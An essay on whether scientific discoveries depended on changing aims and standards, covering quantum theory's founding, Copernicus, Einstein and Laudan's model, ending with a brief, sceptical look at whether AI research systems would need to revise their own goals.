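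A string fixed at both ends can vibrate in one, two or three loops, but not in two and a half. Suppose an electron wave is confined to a length L in the same way, so that a whole number n of half-wavelengths fits into it. The wavelength is then 2L/n. De Broglie's relation makes the momentum h divided by the wavelength, or nh/2L, and the energy of an electron of mass m is its momentum squared divided by 2m:

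E = n²h² / 8mL²

An electron confined to a space a billionth of a metre wide has 0.38, 1.50 and 3.38 electronvolts as its three lowest energies, and it can't have any energy between them. Bohr had imposed whole numbers on his orbits, but here they follow from the way the electron's wave fits into the space. In early 1926 Schrödinger found the wave equation that produces hydrogen's energy levels in the same way.

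He also hoped to explain the emission of light without quantum jumps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle*, he treated the electron as a continuously oscillating cloud of charge. When two vibrations occur together, the cloud pulsates at the difference between their frequencies, much as two slightly mistuned strings produce a beat. A pulsating charge should emit light at that frequency.

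In June 1926 Heisenberg wrote to the physicist Wolfgang Pauli that he considered Schrödinger's claims about visualizability "trash" and that the greatest result of Schrödinger's theory was a way to calculate matrix entries. That October Schrödinger visited Bohr in Copenhagen and argued that quantum jumps are nonsense. He said that if an electron jumps gradually, its frequency should change gradually too, and atoms should not emit sharp colours. If it jumps suddenly, someone should be able to say how it moves during the jump. In Heisenberg's recollection, published more than forty years later, Bohr agreed but replied that this only proves people can't visualize the jumps.

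### How far the two theories agreed

The two theories gave the same energies for hydrogen. Arnold Sommerfeld, who had extended Bohr's model, noticed the agreement almost immediately. In a letter to Schrödinger of 3 February 1926, quoted in *Schrödinger’s Wave Mechanics* (2026), he called Schrödinger's results completely consistent with those of Heisenberg, Born and Dirac. In March Schrödinger published an argument that the theories are equivalent. For a given physical quantity, he calculated a number for each pair of an atom's vibrations by adding up contributions from all of space. These numbers form a table, and such tables obey Heisenberg's rules.

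In that paper, *On the Relation of the Quantum Mechanics of Heisenberg, Born and Jordan to Mine*, Schrödinger wrote that if both theories lasted, choosing between them would in a sense be only a matter of convenience in calculation. But he added that this depends on what people want from physics. Someone who wants only an economical description of observations will regard two mathematically equivalent theories as nearly the same. Schrödinger also wanted a picture, which he thought would help physicists extend the theory to new problems.

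| In March 1926 | Matrix mechanics | Wave mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Standard its author followed | Relate only observable quantities | Describe a continuous process in space |
| What stands for the electron | Infinite tables of numbers | A vibrating cloud of charge |
| Source of the separate energies | The rule for qp − pq | Waves that fit into a space |
| A single state of an atom | No counterpart | One particular vibration |
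| Change over time | An equation for it | No equation until June |

Muller argues that the theories were not yet equivalent when Schrödinger published. Each contained mathematical structures that the other lacked. They could also have predicted different results for an experiment, because Schrödinger spread an electron's charge through space, and someone might have found a way to measure the charge in one part of that space. By Muller's count, the only data both theories were known to fit were four frequencies of hydrogen, and Bohr's old model, as improved by Sommerfeld, still fitted more data.

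The mathematician John von Neumann gave a satisfactory proof that wave mechanics and matrix mechanics are equivalent in 1932 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to The Uncertainty Principle*), but by then physicists had added to both theories and removed parts of them. Hanson (1961), in *Are wave mechanics and matrix mechanics equivalent theories?*, objected that the proofs of 1926 concerned only two ways of calculating, and so could not show that two physical theories are equivalent. Schrödinger may have been trying to show only that both theories describe the same permitted states of an atom.

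Even with these doubts, the episode is close to an experiment on the role of aims. Heisenberg gave up pictures and Schrödinger insisted on them, yet within about eight months of each other they had found most of what became one theory. So the mathematics of quantum theory could be found without giving up pictures, though giving them up may have been one way to find it, and may have been the only way for Heisenberg. The final theory also needed something from each of them. Its states come from Schrödinger's waves, and its rule for position and momentum comes from Born and Jordan's development of Heisenberg's tables.

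Schrödinger did not get the picture he wanted. If the wave of a free electron starts out about as wide as an atom, it will be more than half a metre wide after a millionth of a second, but a detector always finds a whole electron in one place. And the wave for two electrons depends on six coordinates, three for each electron, so it is not a wave in ordinary space. Muller answers that Schrödinger could still calculate a cloud of charge in ordinary space for each electron. But the separate clouds leave out how the positions of the two electrons are related. Schrödinger wrote in *An Undulatory Theory of the Mechanics of Atoms and Molecules* (1926) that his view of matter as nothing but waves might be wrong.

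### Born's probability rule

In the summer of 1926 Born used Schrödinger's equation to study collisions. After an electron hits an atom, its wave spreads in all directions, but the electron is detected in only one. Born proposed that the wave determines the probability of finding the electron in each direction. In a note he added to the proofs, he corrected this, saying that the probability depends on the square of the wave.

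Suppose an electron can reach a point on a screen through two slits, and each slit alone would produce a wave of height 0.1 there. With one slit open, the probability of finding the electron there is 0.1², or 0.01. Ordinary probabilities would add, giving 0.02 with both slits open. But if the two waves arrive in step, their heights add to 0.2 and the probability is 0.2², or 0.04. If they arrive exactly out of step, they cancel and the electron is never found there.

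Born's rule connected the wave with what experimenters count, but it also brought chance into a theory that Schrödinger had designed to be continuous. Schrödinger's equation still determines how the wave develops, but the wave gives only the probability of each result. Born wrote that he was inclined to give up determinism in the world of atoms, though he regarded this as a philosophical question that physics alone could not decide. Schrödinger complained to the physicist Wilhelm Wien that Born was leaving it to the observer's taste which to regard as real, the particle or the wave that guides it.

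In *On the Imaginable Content of Quantum Theoretical Kinematics and Mechanics* (1927), Heisenberg derived the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can specify an electron's position and momentum together. In its modern form, the product of the two uncertainties is at least h/4π. He called this limit the real reason statistics appear in quantum mechanics. Laplace's intellect would need exact positions and momenta, and Heisenberg concluded that determinism had failed because nobody can know both exactly.

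He also redefined *anschaulich*. He now thought people understand a theory intuitively when they can see its consequences in simple cases and know it contains no contradictions. In *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories*, De Regt builds on this redefinition and argues that pictures often help people understand a theory but are not necessary.

### Bohr and Einstein

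Einstein accepted the theory's predictions but told Born in December 1926 that he did not believe God plays dice. For several years he looked for ways around the uncertainty principle. In 1930 he described a box full of light with a shutter that a clock opens for an instant, so that one particle of light escapes at a known time. Weighing the box before and after would also give the particle's energy, from E = mc², but according to the uncertainty principle no one can know both the time and the energy exactly. Bohr replied that a box on a scale moves up and down, and that by Einstein's own theory of gravity a clock's rate depends on its height. This makes the time uncertain by just enough to satisfy the principle.

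In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen considered two particles prepared together and then separated. A physicist who measured the position of one could predict the position of the other exactly, and the same is true of momentum. They assumed that measuring one particle can't disturb the other. They concluded that the distant particle had both properties all along, and that quantum theory is incomplete because it can't give the particle both. Bohr answered that the choice of measurement on one particle determines which concepts anyone can apply to the pair.

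Einstein and Bohr agreed on nearly every calculation but wanted different things from physics. Einstein wanted a theory of what exists whether or not anyone measures it. Bohr thought that words such as "position" and "wave" come from everyday experience and that physicists can use them only to describe an experiment. He presented this as a lesson from relativity, in which Einstein had also revised familiar concepts to suit new knowledge.

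Folse (1990), in *Laudan's Model of Axiological Change and the Bohr-Einstein Debate*, applies Laudan's reticulated model to this dispute. He thinks the model lets philosophers accept much of what Kuhn and other historicists taught without giving in to relativism, and study knowledge scientifically while still saying how people ought to reason. He also values it for encouraging historians to compare the aims scientists profess with the means they use. That comparison is revealing here because Bohr and Einstein used the same theory for different ends.

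### Was determinism unattainable?

Under Laudan's test, people should drop an aim once they have good reason to think they can't reach it. Von Neumann seemed to provide such a reason in 1932, when he published a proof that nobody could make quantum theory deterministic by adding hidden variables, which are further facts about particles that would determine the result of each measurement. But he assumed that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its hidden value must be the sum of theirs, even when nobody can measure all three together. The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out in 1935 that this assumption was unjustified, but few physicists noticed.

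In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a deterministic theory of the kind von Neumann had seemed to rule out, reviving an idea de Broglie had presented in 1927. In Bohm's theory, an electron always has a position, and the wave guides it:

velocity = (h / 2πm) × (how fast the wave's phase changes from place to place)

In Bohm's account of the two-slit experiment, the wave passes through both slits and the electron through one. If the electrons start in positions distributed according to Born's rule, they land in the pattern that quantum theory predicts. No one can find out the starting positions more precisely than that distribution allows, so no one can use the theory to predict where a particular electron will land. Bohm therefore restored determinism and, at least for a single electron, a picture of what happens, but not the exact predictions that Laplace envisioned.

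The price is that distant particles affect one another. For two particles prepared together, the velocity of one depends on where the other is at that moment, however far away. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that every theory of this kind must pay a similar price. His result is easiest to follow in a later version, in which a source sends pairs of particles to two distant laboratories. Each laboratory chooses between two measurements, and each measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose the particles' properties settle all the results in advance and nothing done in one laboratory affects the other. Call the results A and A′ in one laboratory and B and B′ in the other, and consider:

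S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. S is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair of particles, and its average can't exceed 2. Experimenters can measure only one of the four products on each pair, but they can average each product over many pairs and combine the averages. Quantum theory predicts values up to 2.83. In 2015 a team in Delft measured 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20, using electrons 1.3 kilometres apart. The measurements were too quick for a signal at the speed of light to pass between the laboratories. Many other experiments have produced similar results.

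These tests rule out theories in which results depend only on local conditions, whether those conditions fix the results or just their odds. The proof also assumes that the laboratories' choices are independent of the particles' hidden properties. A deterministic theory can survive the tests if it isn't local, as Bohm's does. In 2025 some physicists argued that an experiment on particles tunnelling through barriers contradicts Bohm's theory. That would be surprising, since Bohm built it to give the same statistics as ordinary quantum mechanics.

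So in 1927 physicists had not attained determinism, but nobody had shown that they couldn't. If the new theory was correct, it ruled out only the prediction of every individual result. Laudan's test would have justified giving up that aim, but not the belief that the results have causes. His other test, which asks whether people's aims fit the theories they accept, revealed a conflict, but physicists could resolve it by changing either their aims or their view of the theory. Most stopped demanding determinism, while Einstein kept his aims and regarded the theory as unfinished.

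Einstein wanted more than determinism. In 1952 he told Born that Bohm's way of restoring it seemed "too cheap". He could not say in detail what the right theory would look like. Laudan holds that people should be able to state what they want, so this might count against Einstein's aim. Cíntora replies to Laudan that people often pursue an obscure aim by ruling out what it is not. This is a fair description of Einstein's later work, which was useful to others because Bell started from the argument Einstein published with Podolsky and Rosen in 1935.

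### Did the culture come first?

The historian Paul Forman explained the change differently. In *Weimar Culture, Causality, and Quantum Theory*, first published in the early 1970s, he argued that after Germany lost the First World War, its educated public turned against science, especially explanations by mechanical causes. Oswald Spengler's bestseller *The Decline of the West* expressed this mood. Forman thought physicists adapted by renouncing causality before they had a theory that required it, then welcomed quantum mechanics because it let them do so. He begins with a January 1925 lecture in which the physicist Gustav Mie remarked that physics was developing in parallel with intellectual movements elsewhere.

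If Forman is right, a new standard did come before the discovery, and it came from outside science. In the main reply, made in 1980, the historian John Hendry argued that physicists had reasons within physics to doubt causality. They could not predict when an atom would emit light, and they could not reconcile light's behaviour as a wave with its behaviour as particles. In 1924 Bohr, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers and the American John Slater proposed that atoms conserve energy only on average, and experiments refuted the proposal within about a year. None of the three was German, while Einstein and Max Planck, who both worked in Berlin, defended causality.

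Schrödinger's case is hard for Forman to explain. In a 1922 lecture in Zurich, he argued that the laws of nature might be fundamentally statistical, and four years later he created the theory meant to restore continuity. He credited the idea of statistical laws to his teacher in Vienna, Franz Exner, who had held it before the war. Some historians therefore trace the doubts about causality to Vienna. According to the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine's *An Empirico-Critical Examination of “Vienna Indeterminism”*, their account was the first well-researched alternative to Forman's thesis in thirty years.

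Forman's evidence bears more on why German physicists accepted chance so readily than on how anyone found the theory. Heisenberg gave up electron orbits in his 1925 paper, and Born introduced probabilities a year later to make sense of collisions.

### Physicists' views in 2025

A century after Heisenberg's trip to Heligoland, the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers and asked how they interpret quantum mechanics. More than 1,100 replied. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* gives the shares who favoured each view:

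| Interpretation | Share | Does it restore determinism? | What happens between measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, from Bohr and Heisenberg | 36% | No | Properties have no definite values |
| The theory describes only information | 17% | No | The theory doesn't describe it |
| Many worlds | 15% | Yes, for all the worlds together | The wave branches and every result occurs |
| Bohm's theory | 7% | Yes | Particles follow definite paths |
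| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | No | The wave occasionally shrinks by itself |
| Relational | 4% | No | States exist only between systems |

About a fifth of those who replied favoured a deterministic theory. The respondents were also divided about what the wave is. Forty-seven per cent considered it a useful tool, 36 per cent something real and 8 per cent a description of personal beliefs. Asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits, 31 per cent said yes and 14 per cent no, while 48 per cent called the question meaningless.

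Fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied, and those who did may care more about the subject than most. But CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports varied views at every career stage, so the disagreement doesn't seem to be disappearing with an older generation.

These physicists use the same equations and expect almost the same experimental results, so they can do quantum physics together without agreeing on what it should explain. But the survey's questions were about interpretations, not directly about aims. Someone who chose Copenhagen may want a picture of the atom but think nobody has found a good one. Only 24 per cent thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and 86 per cent thought it valuable to look for a physical or intuitive interpretation of the mathematics. Renato Renner, a theorist in Zurich who studies such questions, defended colleagues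 who only calculate, saying that if everyone were like him, there would be no quantum computer.

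## Did discoveries depend on new aims?

Kepler wanted a physical cause for the orbit of Mars before he found the ellipse, while most physicists stopped demanding determinism only after quantum mechanics had succeeded. The order of events can't settle whether a discovery depended on a new aim, because someone may adopt a new aim and then find a theory that people with the old aim would have found anyway. So there are three things to ask about each discovery:

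1. Did the aim change before the discovery, along with it or afterwards?
2. Did the change help someone find the theory, or did it help others accept it?
3. Could people with the old aim have found the theory?

A discovery fully depended on a new aim only if the aim changed first, the change helped someone make the discovery, and people with the old aim could not have made it.

### What might have happened otherwise

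Letters and drafts often show when people changed their aims and what they did next, but not what they would have done with other aims. We can't know what Newton would have discovered if he had insisted on mechanical explanations, and it isn't clear what else about him would have been different. His distrust of hypotheses also shaped his work on light, so without it his whole career might have changed. Hindsight makes the question harder, because a theory looks easier to reach once we know it.

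The best evidence comes from the rare cases in which people with different aims reach the same theory at about the same time, as Heisenberg and Schrödinger nearly did.

Dependence is also a matter of degree. Suppose 20 researchers work on a problem for ten years. With the old aim, each has a 2 per cent chance of solving it in that time, and with the new aim each has a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

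old aim: 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33 per cent

new aim: 1 − 0.90²⁰ = 88 per cent

In this invented example, the new aim makes a large difference within the decade. But if the field keeps the old aim for fifty years, with 20 new researchers each decade, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. The new aim would have sped up the discovery by about forty years, but it was not necessary.

| Discovery | When did the aim or standard change? | Finding or accepting? | Could people with the old aim have found it? |
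|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | While Newton wrote the *Principia*; later for most readers | Some of both, mostly accepting | Probably, since Newton still wanted a cause, but he had to work without one |
| Ethers | With the theories or after them | Accepting | Yes, Huygens already had a wave theory of light |
| Kepler's ellipse | Before | Finding | Doubtful, since earlier astronomers would have settled for models he rejected |
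| Quantum theory | Partly during the work, mostly afterwards | Some of both | Yes for much of the mathematics, as Schrödinger's waves show |
| Blind trials | The aim stayed the same and the rule changed | Accepting treatments | Yes |

Kepler's is the only case here in which a new aim clearly came before the theory and helped someone find it. Even in his case, the evidence only makes it doubtful that he would have found the theory without the new aim.

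### Copernicus and uniform circular motion

Greek astronomers held that the heavenly bodies move in circles at constant speed, or in combinations of such circles. Ptolemy accepted this ideal but broke it with the equant. In his system, a planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels around a large one. The small circle's centre moves steadily only as seen from a point called the equant. For Mars, the centre of the large circle lies a tenth of its radius away from the Earth, and the equant lies another tenth beyond that. The small circle's centre is therefore between 0.9 and 1.1 radii from the equant. Its real speed varies in proportion to that distance, so it moves 22 per cent faster at its farthest point from the equant than at its nearest.

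Copernicus objected to this in the *Commentariolus*, a sketch of his system that he circulated before 1514. He wrote that he had looked for an arrangement in which everything moves uniformly about its own centre. In his book of 1543, he moved the centre of Mars's large circle to 0.15 of its radius and added a small circle of radius 0.05, with both circles turning at constant speed. The greatest distance is then 1 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 1.1 and the least is 1 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.9, exactly as in Ptolemy's model. In between, the directions differ by only about 3 minutes of arc, which nobody could have detected at the time, so Copernicus had restored the old ideal of uniform motion with almost no loss of accuracy.

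Removing the equant did not require putting the Sun in the centre. Astronomers in the Islamic world, among them Ibn al-Shatir in fourteenth-century Damascus, had also removed it while keeping the Earth in place. In 1973 the historian Noel Swerdlow suggested how Copernicus might have come to move the Earth. While reworking Ptolemy's circles, he could have noticed that a motion around the Sun could replace one circle for each planet. Either the Sun could then carry the planets around the Earth, as Tycho later proposed, or the Earth could join the planets in circling the Sun. In the first arrangement, the sphere that carries Mars would have to pass through the sphere that carries the Sun, which is impossible if the spheres are solid. Other historians dispute this reconstruction, but on Swerdlow's account Copernicus needed only beliefs and standards that were already old.

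Copernicus gave a further reason in his preface, where he complained that astronomers had failed to work out the structure of the universe. His own system fixes the relative sizes of the orbits. For example, Venus never appears more than about 46 degrees from the Sun. When it reaches that angle, the lines from Venus to the Sun and to the Earth form a right angle, so its distance from the Sun is sin 46°, or about 0.72, times the Earth's. Ptolemy had also wanted to know the relative sizes, but his planetary models leave them open. He estimated them by assuming that the spheres fit inside one another without gaps, and Copernicus had a better way to achieve the same aim.

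So Copernicus did not need a new aim. His old one, uniform circular motion, helped him make his discovery and also won him readers. The historian Owen Gingerich found that Erasmus Reinhold, who computed widely used tables from Copernicus's models, had written the axiom of uniform circular motion on the title page of his copy. Reinhold showed much less interest in the moving Earth. But uniform circular motion was a mistaken standard, and within seventy years Kepler had to abandon it to describe Mars correctly.

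### Einstein and the moving magnet

Einstein opened his 1905 paper on relativity with a complaint about how physicists explained a simple experiment. If a wire 10 centimetres long moves at 2 metres per second across a magnetic field of 0.5 tesla, the voltage along it is:

speed × field × length = 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 volts

Moving the magnet past the wire at the same speed also gives 0.1 volts. But physicists explained the two results differently. When the wire moved, they said the magnet pushed directly on the moving charges. When the magnet moved, they said its motion created an electric field, which pushed the charges. The voltage depends only on how the wire and magnet move relative to each other, so Einstein thought the theory made a distinction that the phenomena did not support.

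He proposed that the laws of electricity and light are the same for everyone who moves steadily, and that the speed of light doesn't depend on the motion of its source. To keep both principles, he had to give up the idea that all observers agree on which events happen at the same time. If x and t are the place and time of an event for one observer, then for another who moves at speed v the time is:

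t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Suppose two lamps 300 metres apart beside a railway flash at the same moment by the station's clocks. By the clocks on a train moving at 30 metres per second, the flashes are about a tenth of a trillionth of a second apart.

Others had used this formula before Einstein. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz published equations of this kind in 1904, and the French mathematician Henri Poincaré corrected them in a note he presented less than a month before Einstein submitted his paper. Both kept the ether in their theories. Lorentz regarded t′ as an aid to calculation and still wanted to explain how motion through the ether affects matter. So physicists with the older aim reached the same equations, although they did not draw Einstein's conclusions about time.

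Einstein's complaint doesn't seem to reflect a new aim either. Galileo had pointed out in 1632 that people in a closed cabin can't tell whether their ship is at rest or sailing smoothly. Leibniz had argued against Newton's absolute space on the ground that no one could detect a sideways shift of the whole universe. Einstein extended this kind of argument to light and electricity. He later recalled that he had despaired of finding the true laws by building up from known facts, and had decided to start from a general principle, as in thermodynamics. This was a new method, but its aim was still to find the true laws.

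After Einstein published special relativity, physicists began to require every fundamental theory to satisfy the principle of relativity. The physicist Eugene Wigner observed that they could now use symmetries to find laws, instead of finding symmetries by studying laws as they had before. Heisenberg thought he was following Einstein's example when he restricted his theory to observable quantities. He later recalled telling Einstein this in 1926, and Einstein replying that he might once have reasoned that way, but that it was nonsense all the same. Scientists can therefore learn a standard from one discovery, rightly or wrongly, and use it to make another.

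### How a standard can block a discovery

In 1905 and 1906 the German physicist Walter Kaufmann measured how electric and magnetic fields deflect very fast electrons, and concluded that his results contradicted both Lorentz's theory and Einstein's theory of relativity. Lorentz told Poincaré that he did not know what to do. Einstein admitted in 1907 that the data fitted rival theories better. He thought those theories were less likely to be right because they accounted for fewer phenomena, and later experiments favoured his own.

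Copernicus had a similar problem. If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly during the year. Nobody reliably measured such a shift until 1838, when the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel found one of about a third of an arcsecond. If everyone had abandoned the Copernican system at its first apparent failure, Kepler could not have built on it.

These examples suggest the best argument that discoveries can depend on changing a standard. It often takes years of work to find out what a theory can do. If a standard excludes the theory at the start, nobody does this work or obtains the results that would show the standard to be mistaken. If physicists had strictly required forces to have a mechanism, for example, they would never have calculated the orbits that persuaded them to relax that requirement. In Laudan's model, scientists can use theories to correct standards,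 but only if someone has developed those theories.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that Galileo needed a new standard to defend Copernicus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that Galileo introduced a new kind of rationality, partly through rhetorical deception and partly through striking uses of mathematics. Feyerabend's argument concerns the theory's acceptance rather than its discovery, since Copernicus had developed it long before Galileo defended it.

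The argument about blocked theories is strongest when everyone applies the strict standard to every idea, which scientists seldom do. In 1986, Laudan and seven colleagues published a list of theses about scientific change, including one that scientists judge new frameworks by different standards from established theories. They attributed this thesis to Kuhn, Laudan and Feyerabend, who agreed on little else. Kuhn also thought it useful that scientists weigh their values differently, because some will then take up ideas that most reject. To pursue a blocked theory, a field may therefore need only a looser rule about what is worth working on, or a few people who ignore the strict standard.

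Still, people's aims affect what they are willing to spend years on. Someone who thought that the sole aim of physics was to find mechanisms would have had little reason to work out the mathematics of a force without one.

### Old aims and stubborn data

In October 1900, Max Planck learned of new measurements of the heat radiation from hot objects that contradicted the formula he had been defending. He soon found a formula that fitted them. To derive it, he divided energy into small elements whose size depends on the frequency of the radiation, which introduced the constant now named after him. He later called this an act of desperation and said he had been ready to give up any of his convictions about physics except the two laws of thermodynamics. He then spent years trying to reconcile the constant with the older physics. Kuhn argued in a 1978 book that Planck did not at first mean that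 energy really comes in separate amounts.

Planck's aims had not changed, but he went further than he had intended because measurements did not fit existing theory. The same pattern explains why new standards often come late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes new methods as typically following innovative work, a view it finds in several philosophers. It traces the reason to Hume, who saw that nobody can guarantee in advance that a method will work in an unfamiliar field. People have to try something, see it succeed and then work out what they did right.

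Success may draw attention to a standard without justifying it. *The Kuhnian mode of HPS*, an article on how philosophers should use the history of science, makes this distinction about Kuhn's defence of setting stubborn puzzles aside. Kuhn began with what he saw good scientists do, but the article argues that his defence rests on the value of solving puzzles efficiently, and so would be sound even if no puzzle were stubborn. Similarly, the success of relativity may have led physicists to notice an argument about symmetry that had been good all along.

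Old aims and stubborn data are not always enough. Kepler's predecessors had both, and they did not find the ellipse.

### Is it a new aim or a new means?

Philosophers can redescribe any change in scientists' aims as a change in beliefs about how to achieve a constant aim. If a historian reports that physicists stopped wanting mechanisms and came to want accurate predictions, a philosopher can reply that physicists always aimed at truth, or at solving problems, and learned that accurate predictions were a better means to that aim than mechanisms. Philosophers therefore need a way to tell when such a redescription adds anything.

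Suppose scientists have a fixed goal G, which is to find theories that go on to solve many problems. They keep a record of how often each standard has led them to such theories, and set its weight w in proportion:

w = success rate of the standard / sum of the success rates of all standards

At first, 12 of the 20 theories the scientists chose for their mechanisms succeed, compared with 8 of the 20 they chose for their accuracy. The weights equal the success rates, so they are 0.6 and 0.4. Later the totals are 14 out of 40 and 26 out of 40, and the weights become 0.35 and 0.65. The scientists have learned from their record while G has stayed the same, although someone who looked only at the weights would think their values had been reversed.

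This description is informative if people can tell how well a theory serves G without using the weights, and if the record could have turned out differently. If theories with mechanisms had continued to do better, scientists who wanted G should have given mechanisms more weight, and a historian could check whether they did. Blind trials meet both conditions. Doctors wanted to know which treatments work, they could count recoveries and deaths, and the evidence could have shown that expectations don't matter.

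Other descriptions explain nothing. For example, someone could define G as scoring well by the standards of one's own time:

G(theory, date) = w₁(date) × s₁(theory) + w₂(date) × s₂(theory) + …

Here s is the theory's score on each standard, as in the example of Anna and Ben. The function G never changes, because its definition includes the dates at which the weights change. Anyone can construct such a function for any history, however arbitrary, so a fixed goal in this sense is no evidence that scientists learned anything.

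The number of problems a theory solves depends partly on people's standards, because those standards affect what they count as a problem. Phlogiston chemists would have counted the resemblance between metals, while many of Lavoisier's successors would not. The aim of truth can't settle whether to accept forces without mechanisms unless people also specify how to recognise a true theory. Huygens and Newton both wanted truth but disagreed about how to recognise it.

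Another useful question is whether people at the time appealed to G when they argued for the change. Haygarth and later testers did when they complained that unblinded comparisons gave wrong answers about treatments. Einstein and Bohr could both have said they wanted to understand nature, but neither could have used this to persuade the other, because they disagreed about what understanding requires.

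### Evidence from many cases

Famous episodes are a poor sample, since people can choose the ones that suit their argument. In the 1980s, Laudan and colleagues at Virginia Tech tried to do better. They collected some 250 claims about scientific change and commissioned tests of 32, as McAllister (2018) describes in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*. They rewrote the claims in common terms so the claims could be compared, using "guiding assumptions", for instance, for what Kuhn called a paradigm. The contributors then checked the claims against episodes such as Galileo's support for Copernicus and Newton's rejection of a mechanical ether.

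The 1986 list contains three incompatible claims about what happens to methodological rules when guiding assumptions change: they always change, they sometimes change, or they don't change. Laudan and colleagues cite Laudan for "sometimes" and Kuhn, at different dates, for the other two. They also list the claim that the aims of science change over time.

*Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan, Laudan and Laudan, 1988) published the results. It concluded that large sets of guiding assumptions exist in the physical sciences and matter. It found no basis for the special importance that some philosophers had given to novel predictions, or for the claim that anomalies hardly matter. The result on prediction agrees with what Brush found in physicists' papers on relativity. But the tested claims concerned guiding assumptions and theories, and seem not to have included the claim about changing aims.

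One of the studies bears on whether scientists needed new standards to accept a new theory. If they could acquire them only in training, older scientists should rarely have switched. The historian Carleton Perrin recorded the ages of 69 French chemists and when each adopted Lavoisier's theory, and his results counted against the claim that the young switch first and a few elderly opponents hold out. He followed a method that David Hull and two colleagues had applied to 67 British scientists after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. McAllister reports that those who accepted evolution within ten years had an average age of 39.6 in 1859, compared with 48.1 for those who did not. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation, and among those who changed their minds, older scientists did so as quickly as younger ones.

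McAllister considers these two studies sound because they compare many people, but he is much more critical of the rest of the project. Most of the 32 claims are that one thing tends to go with another, and a single episode can't show how often that happens. He thinks case studies are good for suggesting hypotheses, which people then have to test on larger samples. Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, adds that all the episodes came from the physical sciences and that only one author examined each. Hudson (2006), in *The Relevance of History to Philosophy of Science*, disagrees with critics who deny that historical cases can serve as evidence.

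Another objection applies to tests of standards in particular. Suppose the standard is that a new theory should keep its predecessor's successes, and historians find an accepted theory that did not. *The Kuhnian mode of HPS* points out that the theory may be at fault rather than the standard.

The physicist and philosopher James Cushing criticised the project in *The justification and selection of scientific theories* (1989). He found the idea of testing models of science appealing, but doubted that the history of science could confirm or refute them in this way. In his own studies of high-energy physics, he argued that successful work had led physicists to change what they counted as an explanation, and even to change the goals of science. He thought only very general demands, such as not contradicting oneself, stay constant.

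One of the programmes he studied shows why physicists might change their goals. In the 1950s they calculated electrical effects as a series of corrections, each roughly a hundredth the size of the last. For the strong force between particles in the nucleus, the corresponding ratio was about 15, so the corrections grew. Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley and others stopped looking for basic constituents and tried to derive the properties of all such particles from the requirement that they be consistent with one another. In 1973 other physicists found that the force between quarks becomes weak at short distances, which made the older kind of calculation usable there. Most of the field then returned to theories with basic constituents.

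On the whole, this supports Cushing's view that aims follow success and failure. But Chew's approach also led to a formula that Gabriele Veneziano published in 1968, from which string theory developed. Physicists still disagree about whether string theory describes the world, so it is too early to count it as a major discovery that a new aim made possible.

### Whose aims?

So far, "the aim of physics" has meant whatever most physicists wanted. Hull doubted that such aims explain much. In his 1988 book *Science as a Process*, he argued that scientists work mainly for recognition from their colleagues. They check one another's results because they want to use them and would suffer if they relied on bad ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared this to a market, which can serve the public even though each trader seeks a profit. Science can then produce reliable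 knowledge even if most scientists are driven by something else.

Hardcastle goes further in *Are there scientific goals?* (1999), arguing that a given time and place has no distinctively scientific goals, only the goals that individual scientists or their communities happen to have. Hardcastle's example is the discovery of the structure of DNA. James Watson's memoir illustrates the point by describing how badly he and Francis Crick wanted to beat the chemist Linus Pauling to the answer.

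Other philosophers object to general claims about what science is for. *Aimless science* recommends that philosophers stop talking about "the aim of science" and say whether they are describing what scientists do, evaluating it, prescribing something or defining a word. Lusk and Elliott (2024), in *Against global aims for science*, favour looking at the local aims of particular inquiries.

The question about discoveries still makes sense despite these doubts, because historians can ask what Copernicus or Einstein wanted. But the doubts make it harder to claim that science has always had one abstract goal. A goal can't explain why anyone changed their standards if nobody can say who held it.

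If Hull is right, historians should also look at what communities reward. Communities sometimes reward work they did not expect. The Paris Academy worded its prize question on diffraction in terms that suited the particle theory of light, but then gave the prize to Fresnel for his wave theory.

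## Must an AI system revise its goals to make such discoveries?

The history of changing aims suggests an argument about AI systems that do research:

1. Some of the greatest scientific advances required new aims.
2. An AI system will need whatever human scientists needed to make advances of that kind.
3. Such a system must therefore be able to change its own goal.

If the argument is sound, people who want AI to make these discoveries will have to give up the simplest way of controlling a system, which is to set its goals.

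The evidence for the first premise is weak. Only Kepler's ellipse clearly resulted in part from a new aim, and an astronomer with the old aims might have found it eventually.

The second premise is also doubtful, because people need aims to keep them working on a problem and machines may not. Kepler's aims kept him working on the orbit of Mars for years, but a program will do the same calculations if someone tells it that an error of 8 minutes of arc is too large. Someone still has to come up with that standard, and the argument is about whether a person could do this or the system must.

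### From a field's aims to a system's objective

"Aim" also has two senses in the argument. In the history of science, a new aim usually means that most people in a field came to want something different. In the conclusion, "aim" means the objective of one system.

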